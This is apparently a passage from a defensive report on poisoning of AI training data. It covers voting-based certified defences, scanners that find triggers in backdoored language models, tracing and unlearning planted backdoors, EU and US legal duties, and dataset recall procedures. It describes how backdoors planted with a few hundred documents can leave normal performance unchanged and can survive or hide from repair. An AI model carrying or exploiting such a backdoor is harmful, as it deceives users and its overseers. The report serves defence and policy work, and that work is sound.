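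Checking whether independent sources agree could help catch false claims, which survive both quality filters and rewriting. Nobody appears to have tested this against poison in pretraining text, and the hard part would be deciding which sources are independent. Suppose 190 pages on the Pravda network's sites repeat a false story, and one page on each of five independent sites contradicts it. Then 97% of the pages support the story. If the developer counts the network as one source, only one of the six sources, or 17%, supports it.

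Shared ownership and copied text can reveal such groups, but a list of official domains is not enough, as the widely copied Chinese news scripts showed. Agreement between sources is also a poor test of new or obscure facts, because a true one may have only one source. Developers would do better to give such text less weight, or check a sample of it, than to delete it automatically.

No recall figures have been published for these source-based measures, as they have for the detectors. Developers could measure recall with the method Graf and colleagues used for comments, by adding harmless, labelled test passages to saved pages, running the pages through their filters, and counting how many passages got through. They could repeat the test after every change to the filters, as long as they kept the altered pages out of the training data.

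## What can a developer do about poison that gets through?

Screening before training misses some poison, and ordinary post-training removes only some of what models learn from it. Developers can train in a way that stops a few bad examples from changing the result. They can also inspect the finished model for backdoors and try to remove any they find.

### Letting many models vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a method of this kind for models that classify images. It has three steps:

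1. Compute a hash of each training example and use it to assign the example to one of *k* parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Show a new picture to all *k* models and return the label with the most votes.

The hash depends only on the example, so a poisoner who adds one example cannot move any of the others to a different part. One added or removed example therefore changes one part, one model and at most one vote. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may join another. Training also has to be repeatable, or a model might change its vote by chance. Levine and Feizi ensured this by sorting the examples and fixing the random numbers used in training.

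Suppose the winning label has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂. At worst, each change takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. The answer is therefore safe against

⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂) / 2⌋

changes, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the lead is an even number and a tie would go to the runner-up, the guarantee is one change smaller.

For example, suppose that 60 of 100 models vote "cat", 39 vote "dog" and one votes for something else. "Cat" would still win 50 to 49 if ten models switched their votes from "cat" to "dog", but it would lose 49 to 50 if eleven did.

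The developer doesn't need a clean copy of the data to use this guarantee. If an attacker made at most ten changes, models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer, though that answer could still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors. A picture that contains a trigger goes through the same vote as any other picture.

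The guarantee cannot exceed *k*/2 changes, so a developer who wants a stronger guarantee needs more models. But each model then learns from fewer examples and makes more mistakes. The table shows this tradeoff for two standard image collections. The last column gives the number of changes at which the guarantee still covers half of the test pictures, counting only pictures that the vote labels correctly.

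| Collection | Models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, as the vote is wrong on most pictures |

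Digits are so simple that a model can learn something useful from about 20 images of them. Photographs are harder, and increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 made both the accuracy and the guarantee worse.

Results are much better when the attacker can change only the labels. Every model can then learn from all the pictures, and the developer has to divide up only the labels. With 1,000 models, this version labelled 89.0% of the photographs correctly and withstood 392 changed labels. It would suit a project that takes pictures from a trusted archive and asks volunteers to label them.

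*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the general guarantee by using each example to train several models. But there may not be much more to gain. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture is true and the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from few examples.

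### Why language models are harder

To guarantee that the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor could not change an answer, a developer would need at least 500 separately trained models, even if they all agreed on that answer. Dividing the study's largest training set, 260 billion tokens, among 500 models would give each one 520 million. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, 1/500 the size of the model it would help replace. All 500 would also have to run for every answer.

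Voting is also harder with text, because models can word the same answer in many ways and so split the vote. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore separates two guarantees. The first is that poison cannot change the wording at all, and the second is that it cannot produce a particular harmful text. In a test with 20 models and one changed example, the first guarantee covered an average of about six tokens and the second at least 20.

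They also applied voting to an agent that chooses which software tool to use. They divided 50,000 examples among 500 copies of a language model with 1 billion parameters and fine-tuned each copy on its 100 examples. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples to make the agent choose a different tool. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On one graphics card, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would remove the delay but would require far more hardware.

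This is an advance for small fine-tuning collections, but it does not protect against poison in pretraining data, because all 500 copies start from the same pretrained model. If that model has a backdoor, every copy could inherit it and vote the same way.

Voting can also help against attacks too large for the guarantee to cover. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a preference dataset to make models insert a chosen name or topic into their answers. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model, but never more than 5.8% against a vote of 20 models. Each of the 20 trained on roughly the same share of poison as the single model but only about a twentieth as many poisoned examples, which fits the evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

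### Looking for a backdoor without its trigger

A developer can check a finished model for signs of a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that works because backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training data. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Some of these outputs reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.

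The scanner then picks out fragments that recur in the outputs and tests each as a possible trigger. The model tends to process a real trigger separately from the rest of the prompt, and the trigger makes the output less varied and different from the usual answer. The fragment often doesn't need to match the trigger exactly, because many backdoors also respond to part of their trigger.

Other methods compare the suspect model with clean ones. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not a backdoor that those prompts never set off. The researchers then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for the largest differences. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune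 Weights* (2026) compares how fine-tuning changed the weights of suspect and clean models.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. To search for a trigger, they added each of about 24,000 random tokens to test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour appeared.

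| Method | What the defender needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | 36 of 41 with a fixed reply, 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Matching internal activity | The files and a clean reference model | All 8 backdoored models stood out | No simple rate, because the result is a ranking |
| Comparing weight changes | The files and several clean models | All | 2 of 6 clean models, or none after a correction |
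| Trying single tokens | The files and a behaviour to look for | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings | Many harmless tokens scored highly on some models |

These results are encouraging, but the samples of clean models are small. Even if the Microsoft scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would still flag none in a sample of 13 about 5% of the time. The two false alarms from the weight comparison came from clean models that the researchers had trained at a different speed, so a harmless difference in training can look like tampering.

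The last row of the table makes the token search look better than it is, because Hughes and colleagues always included the real trigger among the candidates. A defender could do the same for one-token triggers by trying the whole vocabulary. But with 100,000 tokens there are 10 billion possible pairs, so this soon becomes impractical for phrases. Three automated methods that searched for a trigger without a list of candidates never found one.

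Matching internal activity works best when the trigger has a meaning. If a backdoor responds to a particular topic, prompts about related topics also tend to stand out, which gives a human auditor a clue. A meaningless string has no related topics to provide that clue. A clean reference model may also be hard to find if several developers trained on the same poisoned web pages. A comment on *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the comparison can't reveal a hidden behaviour that every reference model shares.

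The Microsoft scanner avoids this problem because it needs no reference model, but it depends on the model having memorised the poison. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also warns that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed reply and should be only one of several defences.

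All four sets of tests used backdoors that researchers planted after pretraining. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions of web pages might leave weaker traces. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned during pretraining would be a good test.

A developer can also watch for a backdoor while the model is in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that applied simple classifiers to a model's internal activity. A triggered prompt scored higher than an ordinary one in more than 99% of random pairs, even though the classifiers were trained without any examples of the trigger. Such a classifier could be used to stop a harmful answer, but it can't detect the backdoor until somebody uses the trigger.

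### Tracing the behaviour to its sources

After finding a bad behaviour, a developer needs to find the training examples that caused it. This is fairly easy if the trigger is unusual, since a text search of the training data will find every document that contains it. A slanted opinion is harder to trace, because legitimate documents discuss the same subject. Estimating each document's influence on the behaviour could help rank the likely sources, if the developer has enough compute.

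The developer should then search everything else from the same account, website or upload. Someone who planted one document has probably planted others, perhaps with a different trigger. After removing them all, the developer can publish their hashes for other users of the data.

This requires more detail than a lineage record that only names the datasets. The developer needs the exact text used in training, after any filtering and rewriting, along with each document's original address, capture date and the contributor's account if there was one. Keeping the text is cheap, since the 23.7 terabytes of pretraining data mentioned earlier would fit on a few hard drives. Linking every processed document to its source takes more work, and it is very hard to do afterwards if the software discarded the source information.

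### Retraining or unlearning

Retraining without the poison is the surest remedy, but it takes the most compute. For Olmo 3, it could mean processing up to 5.9 trillion tokens again and then repeating every later stage. Restarting from a copy saved partway through pretraining would hardly help, because if 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through the data, the first appears on average after 0.4% of the training (1/251). Poison in post-training data takes much less compute to remove, because the developer can restart from the pretrained model. Removing poison from a voting system takes even less compute. If a developer withdraws ten examples from a system of 500 models, at most ten of the models need retraining.

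The developer might not have to find every poisoned document. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted worked with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100, so removing 150 of the 250 might have been enough. Other attacks work even when only a small part of their poison remains, so the developer still has to test the retrained model with the trigger.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows a behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. If the trigger is known, the developer can train the model to answer normally when the trigger is present. Souly and colleagues found that training against the behaviour worked, but Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which training against a backdoor only made it harder to detect. The developer should therefore test the repaired model on variations of the trigger as well as the exact one.

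Hughes and colleagues tried removing parts of the network, hoping that the backdoor occupied only a small area. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, cut the success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost roughly a quarter of their score on a test of general knowledge. Removing 90% of the network made backdoors that changed the tone of answers more effective, while scores on the knowledge test fell to the level of guessing.

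More selective repairs look better. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that switching off certain internal features suppressed a language-switching backdoor in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. However, the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so a developer could easily switch off the wrong ones. For unknown triggers, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a method that trains a model to behave well even when its internal activity is disturbed. This improved backdoor removal in the models tested but does not guarantee that a backdoor will be removed.

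Repairs take time, so a developer may need to block a known trigger or return to an older model in the meantime. Limiting an agent's permissions, for example by blocking downloads from unapproved sites, reduces the harm a surviving backdoor can do.

These repair experiments used models that researchers had poisoned on purpose, so they do not show whether any company has traced and removed a planted backdoor in a production model. A company that had done so might prefer not to announce it. Developers can test whether their own records are good enough by running a rehearsal, in which one team adds harmless marked documents to a small training run and another tries to trace the resulting behaviour to its source and remove it.

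## Who is responsible for protecting public corpora?

The people who do much of the work of keeping records, checking contributions and repairing models gain little in return. A volunteer who corrects a Wikipedia article protects every model that later trains on it, but the developers of those models owe the volunteer nothing. A small non-profit that adds hashes to an image list gets no share of what the list's users earn.

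Useful work may not get done when its benefits are spread across many users. Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads of ten image datasets in six months. Suppose that adding hashes to all ten costs $20,000 and that a hash check is worth $50 to each downloader. The hashes would be worth roughly $40,000 within half a year, but no single downloader would pay $20,000 for a $50 benefit, and a maintainer who trains no models has little reason to pay either.

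The mismatch is smaller where poison also bothers a site's own visitors. Wikipedia's volunteers remove vandalism for readers, which incidentally benefits model developers. The mismatch is largest for expired domains and abandoned blogs, which may get no traffic except from crawlers.

### What each party can do

| Party | What it can do | What happens now |
|---|---|---|
| Site owners | Require accounts, limit how fast people post, remove spam | About 23% of pages with comments accept posts without an account |
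| Maintainers | Publish hashes, delay snapshots, withdraw bad items | Some image lists have hashes, but several newer datasets do not |
| Hubs | Require documentation, scan uploads, warn downloaders | Scanners look mainly for malware, and documentation is patchy |
| Developers | Check hashes, screen by source, keep records, test models | Most filter for quality, and few disclose their data |
| Governments | Set duties, pay for shared work, run a reporting service | Most of what exists is advice or has yet to apply |

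Site owners never agreed to protect anyone's training data, and some would prefer that AI companies stop crawling their sites. But they dislike spam, so Graf and colleagues suggest measures that help against both spam and poisoning, such as rate limits and tools that flag repetitive comments. Most comment sections run on WordPress, so a safer default setting there could protect a huge number of sites whose owners have never heard of data poisoning. It would do less for old sites that nobody updates.

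Hubs could do more to protect the datasets they host. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study that found that only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face had a model card, the page that describes a model and its training. A hub could display a warning on any dataset without hashes or a stated source. Hubs that require people to log in also have a record of who downloaded a file, unlike maintainers of plain web lists.

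The strongest case is for giving developers final responsibility. A poisoned document cannot cause harm through a model until a developer trains on it, and only the developer sees the whole corpus, chooses how much to trust each part and decides whether to release the model. Developers still depend on others for facts they cannot recover themselves, such as which account posted a comment.

### What official guidance asks for

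NIST (2025) divides the work of protecting web datasets: "the provider publishes cryptographic hashes, and the downloader verifies the training data." It warns that finding poison in a large corpus "may be very difficult" and suggests that application developers treat models as "untrusted system components" and limit the damage a bad output can do. NIST describes the document as voluntary guidance.

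*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends that dataset maintainers publish hashes, periodically re-download the content they list, and remove or flag anything that has changed. It also recommends that publishers of snapshots copy pages in random order or hold edits for review. Under its guidance, users should discard files that fail a hash check and keep the rest in a signed database. If the database fails its own check before a training run, they should stop the run and audit the data.

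The agencies also want maintainers to certify, "to the best of their ability", that a dataset contained nothing malicious or inaccurate when they published it. LAION could not honestly certify that for 5.5 billion image-text pairs, and a volunteer project would be unwise to sign such a statement. A certificate would be more useful if it listed the checks a maintainer had run and their results. Elsewhere, the agencies request something similar when they ask maintainers and developers for evidence that their filters work, such as test results.

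The agencies concede that web crawls have no trusted curator and no original version to hash. They suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. They tell organisations that cannot afford proper checks that "the use of web-crawled datasets is not recommended" until better infrastructure exists. If everyone followed this advice, universities and small companies would stop using crawls while the largest developers carried on, although the agencies call even those developers' filtering "a best-effort endeavor". The trade publication CPO Magazine objected that nobody can screen everything at the scale of the web.

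Two pieces of the agencies' advice are outdated. One is to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples. The agencies recommend this only when there are few poisoned examples, but in experiments that Souly and colleagues published later that year, a few hundred were enough to poison a model, however much clean text surrounded them. The other is to suspect an attack when a model's performance changes abruptly. Hu and colleagues showed with poisoned agents that a backdoor can leave ordinary performance unchanged.

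### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act mentions data poisoning in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers of these systems to take, "where appropriate", "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks" on training data and on pre-trained components. The duty falls on the company that offers the finished system, not on the volunteers whose text it used. That is fair, but a company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model usually can't inspect that model's corpus.

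It also has little technical detail to go on. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law.

Providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, must also publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must list all large public datasets they used, name their crawlers and give the collection periods. They must also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Smaller companies need only list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

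These summaries exist mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, but defenders could use them too. If somebody shows that a named dataset contains poison, the summaries should show which developers used it. They would help much less with poison on an obscure site. A developer who scraped the 33.9 million domains in Common Crawl's May 2026 release would list only about 3.4 million of them, leaving out most of the small and neglected ones.

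Compliance started slowly. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The Commission could not yet enforce the rule then, so the number may have grown since.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers the security of software and connected devices. It creates a category called open-source software stewards, which are organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source projects intended for commercial use. Article 24, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA*, requires a steward to "put in place and document in a verifiable manner a cybersecurity policy". The European Commission adds that stewards must cooperate with the authorities and report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, but cannot be fined for breaking these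 rules.

Most datasets probably fall outside this law. It defines software as the part of an information system that consists of computer code (BCLP, *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's obligations*, 2026), and a list of captioned images does not fit that definition. A corpus of code is a harder case, but files collected to train a model are not obviously part of an information system. Download tools are software, but Fermigier's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 exempts individual contributors and projects that earn no money.

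Manufacturers are less able to avoid responsibility. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, they must already report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. Fermigier gives the first deadline as 24 hours. A company that sold a program containing a backdoored model might therefore have to report it once somebody used the backdoor, but would not have to report merely finding poison in its training data. The law does not cover web services.

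US state laws on frontier AI would rarely require anyone to report a poisoned corpus either. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which covers outcomes such as harm from a catastrophic risk, or interference with a model's weights that leads to death or injury. A company that discovers poison before training, or finds and removes a backdoor before anyone is hurt, would normally have nothing to report. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline and appears to take a similar approach. Neither law imposes a duty on people who maintain public datasets.

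The table gives the position in December 2026. Its dates for the Cyber Resilience Act follow Springlex's *Article 71 Entry into force and application*.

| Text | Who has to act | Does it apply yet? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy and joint agency guidance | Nobody, since both are voluntary | Available since March and May 2025 |
| AI Act, data poisoning in high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
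| AI Act, training summaries | Providers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026. Older models have until 2 August 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, incident reports | Manufacturers | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, stewards | Organisations that support open-source software | From 11 December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Since January 2026 |
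| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | From 1 January 2027 |

The only rule in force that directly concerns the contents of a general training corpus is a transparency rule, written more for copyright than for security. If legislators want to cover datasets, the steward category is a reasonable model because it places light duties on an institution and none on individual volunteers.

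### Reporting poisoned data

A researcher who finds a weakness in a dataset usually has to track down the maintainer. Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of all ten image datasets in their study and put backup copies of some of the hashes online. Six of the datasets then gained hashes. This is encouraging, but all six belong to Google or LAION, so it is weak evidence of how a smaller or inactive project would respond.

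That warning concerned a weakness that each maintainer could fix alone. A report that particular documents are poisoned is harder to handle, because the finder may be unsure whether they are malicious and developers may already have trained on them. Software users can look up a malicious release in a public database such as OSV, but there appears to be no comparable register for poisoned data. The finder can only email the maintainer or post on the dataset's page and hope that the developers who used the data see it.

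Andres Freund reported the XZ backdoor privately a day before warning the public, which gave Linux distributors time to prepare. A weakness in how a maintainer makes snapshots should also be reported privately first. But if a published dataset already contains poison, hundreds of unknown people may have copies, and no private message can reach them all. Delay then mainly helps the attacker, so the maintainer should confirm the finding and publish a warning quickly.

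Companies have reasons to keep quiet about poison in their own corpora, since a report could reveal which data they used and might invite a copyright claim or bad publicity. A neutral organisation could remove some of that risk by accepting confidential reports and publishing only the affected dataset's name and the hashes of the suspect items. It could start small, because a useful report needs little more than the dataset's version, the suspect items, how somebody found them and a contact address.

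### What a recall would need

A dataset recall would involve these steps:

1. The maintainer gives every release a permanent version number and keeps a list of its contents.
2. After confirming a report, the maintainer publishes hashes of the bad items. For web text, the notice also includes addresses and capture dates, because different extraction software produces different text and therefore different hashes.
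3. The maintainer marks the old version as withdrawn and releases a corrected one.
4. Hubs notify the people who downloaded it, along with anyone who hosts a copy or has built another dataset from it.
5. Developers search their records for models that trained on the old version, then test and if necessary repair them.

The notice is easy to produce. Hashes for 250 documents take 8 kilobytes, and nobody can learn from them how the poison worked. Some of the other steps have precedents, since LAION has published a cleaned list and earlier versions of The Stack required users to update their copies. The fourth and fifth steps are the weak points, because a maintainer whose dataset can be downloaded without logging in doesn't know whom to notify, and a developer without lineage records cannot tell whether the notice matters.

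Maintainers also need to guard against false reports. Someone who wants to keep accurate articles out of future training data could accuse their authors of poisoning. Maintainers should check the evidence, let contributors respond and record who decided what. Investigators need a locked copy of the removed items, since deleting everything would destroy the evidence for the decision.

### Who pays?

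The official texts add to the work without supplying money for it. Some simple estimates, at $20 an hour, suggest what defenders could and could not buy:

| Task | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check 3,000 random articles in a small Wikipedia, one minute each | 50 | $1,000 |
| Have two people listen to all of Common Voice's English recordings | 7,500 | $150,000 |
| Check every edit to the English Wikipedia for a year, 30 seconds each | 300,000 | $6 million |
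| Read one monthly Common Crawl release, one minute per page | 36 million | $730 million |

The first task achieves a lot with few resources. If one article in a thousand has a serious problem, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample would almost certainly miss a few planted articles among a million, so it can check an edition's general quality but can't be relied on to detect an attack. The last task isn't worth doing, however few resources it takes.

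Actual funding has been small by comparison. In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly gave Common Crawl $250,000 each. At the same hourly rate, the combined $500,000 would pay people to read about 0.07% of one monthly release. It would achieve much more if spent on shared tools, such as software that separates comments from articles or a reporting service that many datasets could use.

Developers have good reason to pay for this work, since each would otherwise have to repeat it. A joint fund would ease their reluctance to pay for a benefit that competitors get free. It should pay for maintainers' time as well as software. Lasse Collin, who maintained XZ Utils unpaid, needed a trustworthy colleague more than another security tool. A maintainer who relies on a few AI companies for money might hesitate to criticise them, so people other than the donors would need to choose the recipients.

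### Does publishing data help attackers?

Some developers keep their corpora secret, and security is one argument for doing so. Graf and colleagues point out that open projects reveal their exact sources and filters, which an attacker could study in advance. The attacks that Carlini and colleagues examined also depended on public information, namely the addresses in an image list and Wikimedia's live progress reports on its snapshots.

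Nobody has yet measured how much this helps, according to Graf and colleagues. Their results are mildly reassuring, because feedback from the filters barely helped planted comments survive. In their basic method, the attacker also did not know which pages a developer would use. Keeping the corpus secret would not prevent that kind of attack, because the text is already spread across the public web.

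The evidence for openness is stronger. Outsiders found the expired domains because the image lists were public. Because the Olmo developers had released their filters, Graf and colleagues could measure how many comments survive filtering. Other researchers found state media text by searching open corpora. Keeping data secret hinders honest investigators as well as attackers. Chen and colleagues showed that programs written by commercial models contained scam addresses, but they could not check whether those addresses were in the training data.

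However, openness only helps if somebody inspects the data. Many people downloaded one of LAION's lists while its page had no documentation, and few of them are likely to have examined it closely. Outsiders may also discover a problem too late for models already trained on the data.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the most useful secrets are short-lived. A maintainer can hide the random order of the next snapshot until the copying is over, or keep a spam detector's current settings private, without hiding the data. Similarly, a developer could publish a single hash of a whole corpus before training and release the data afterwards. The hash doesn't reveal the data, but outsiders can later use it to confirm that they are examining the same files. Attackers would still learn something from the published data about the next corpus, which will probably be similar.

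Copyright and privacy can prevent a developer from publishing its full corpus, however strong the security reasons for doing so. The developer could instead let independent researchers search the corpus under supervision. This is a weaker check than open data because the developer chooses who gets access, but it would have settled the question about the scam addresses.

### Who loses from stricter entry rules?

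Languages with little text online need the most protection. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could saturate them more easily, since there are fewer genuine pages to dilute the planted ones.

Yet the usual remedies also do the most harm to these languages. A rule that accepts a statement only when it appears on many independent sites works tolerably for English but could remove most of what a small community has written about its own history. Carlini and colleagues cite an earlier warning that careless filtering is likely to erase the experiences of marginalised groups.

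Preferring established publishers can even increase the share of propaganda in a corpus. In the 2025 crawl data that Li, Haider and colleagues studied, state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages. If a developer kept all of these because they came from recognised outlets, but discarded half of the remaining pages as unverified, the state media share would rise to about 30%. In English, the same rule would raise the share from 0.19% to 0.38%, which a developer would hardly notice.

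Paid reviewers who speak the language could help choose sources and check samples. They can tell a local newspaper from a site that imitates one, and they know which subjects are likely to attract manipulation. A developer who cannot find such reviewers should state how little the text has been checked.

Graf and colleagues recommend requiring an account before someone can comment or edit, which makes mass spam harder. Requiring a legal name could silence people who write anonymously because they could lose their job or their freedom, and the remaining text would then lean towards whatever is safe to say. A pseudonymous account with a visible history and a limit on how fast it can post provides much of the same protection against spam. Real names would not have stopped the attackers who published malicious npm packages, because they used credentials stolen from genuine maintainers.
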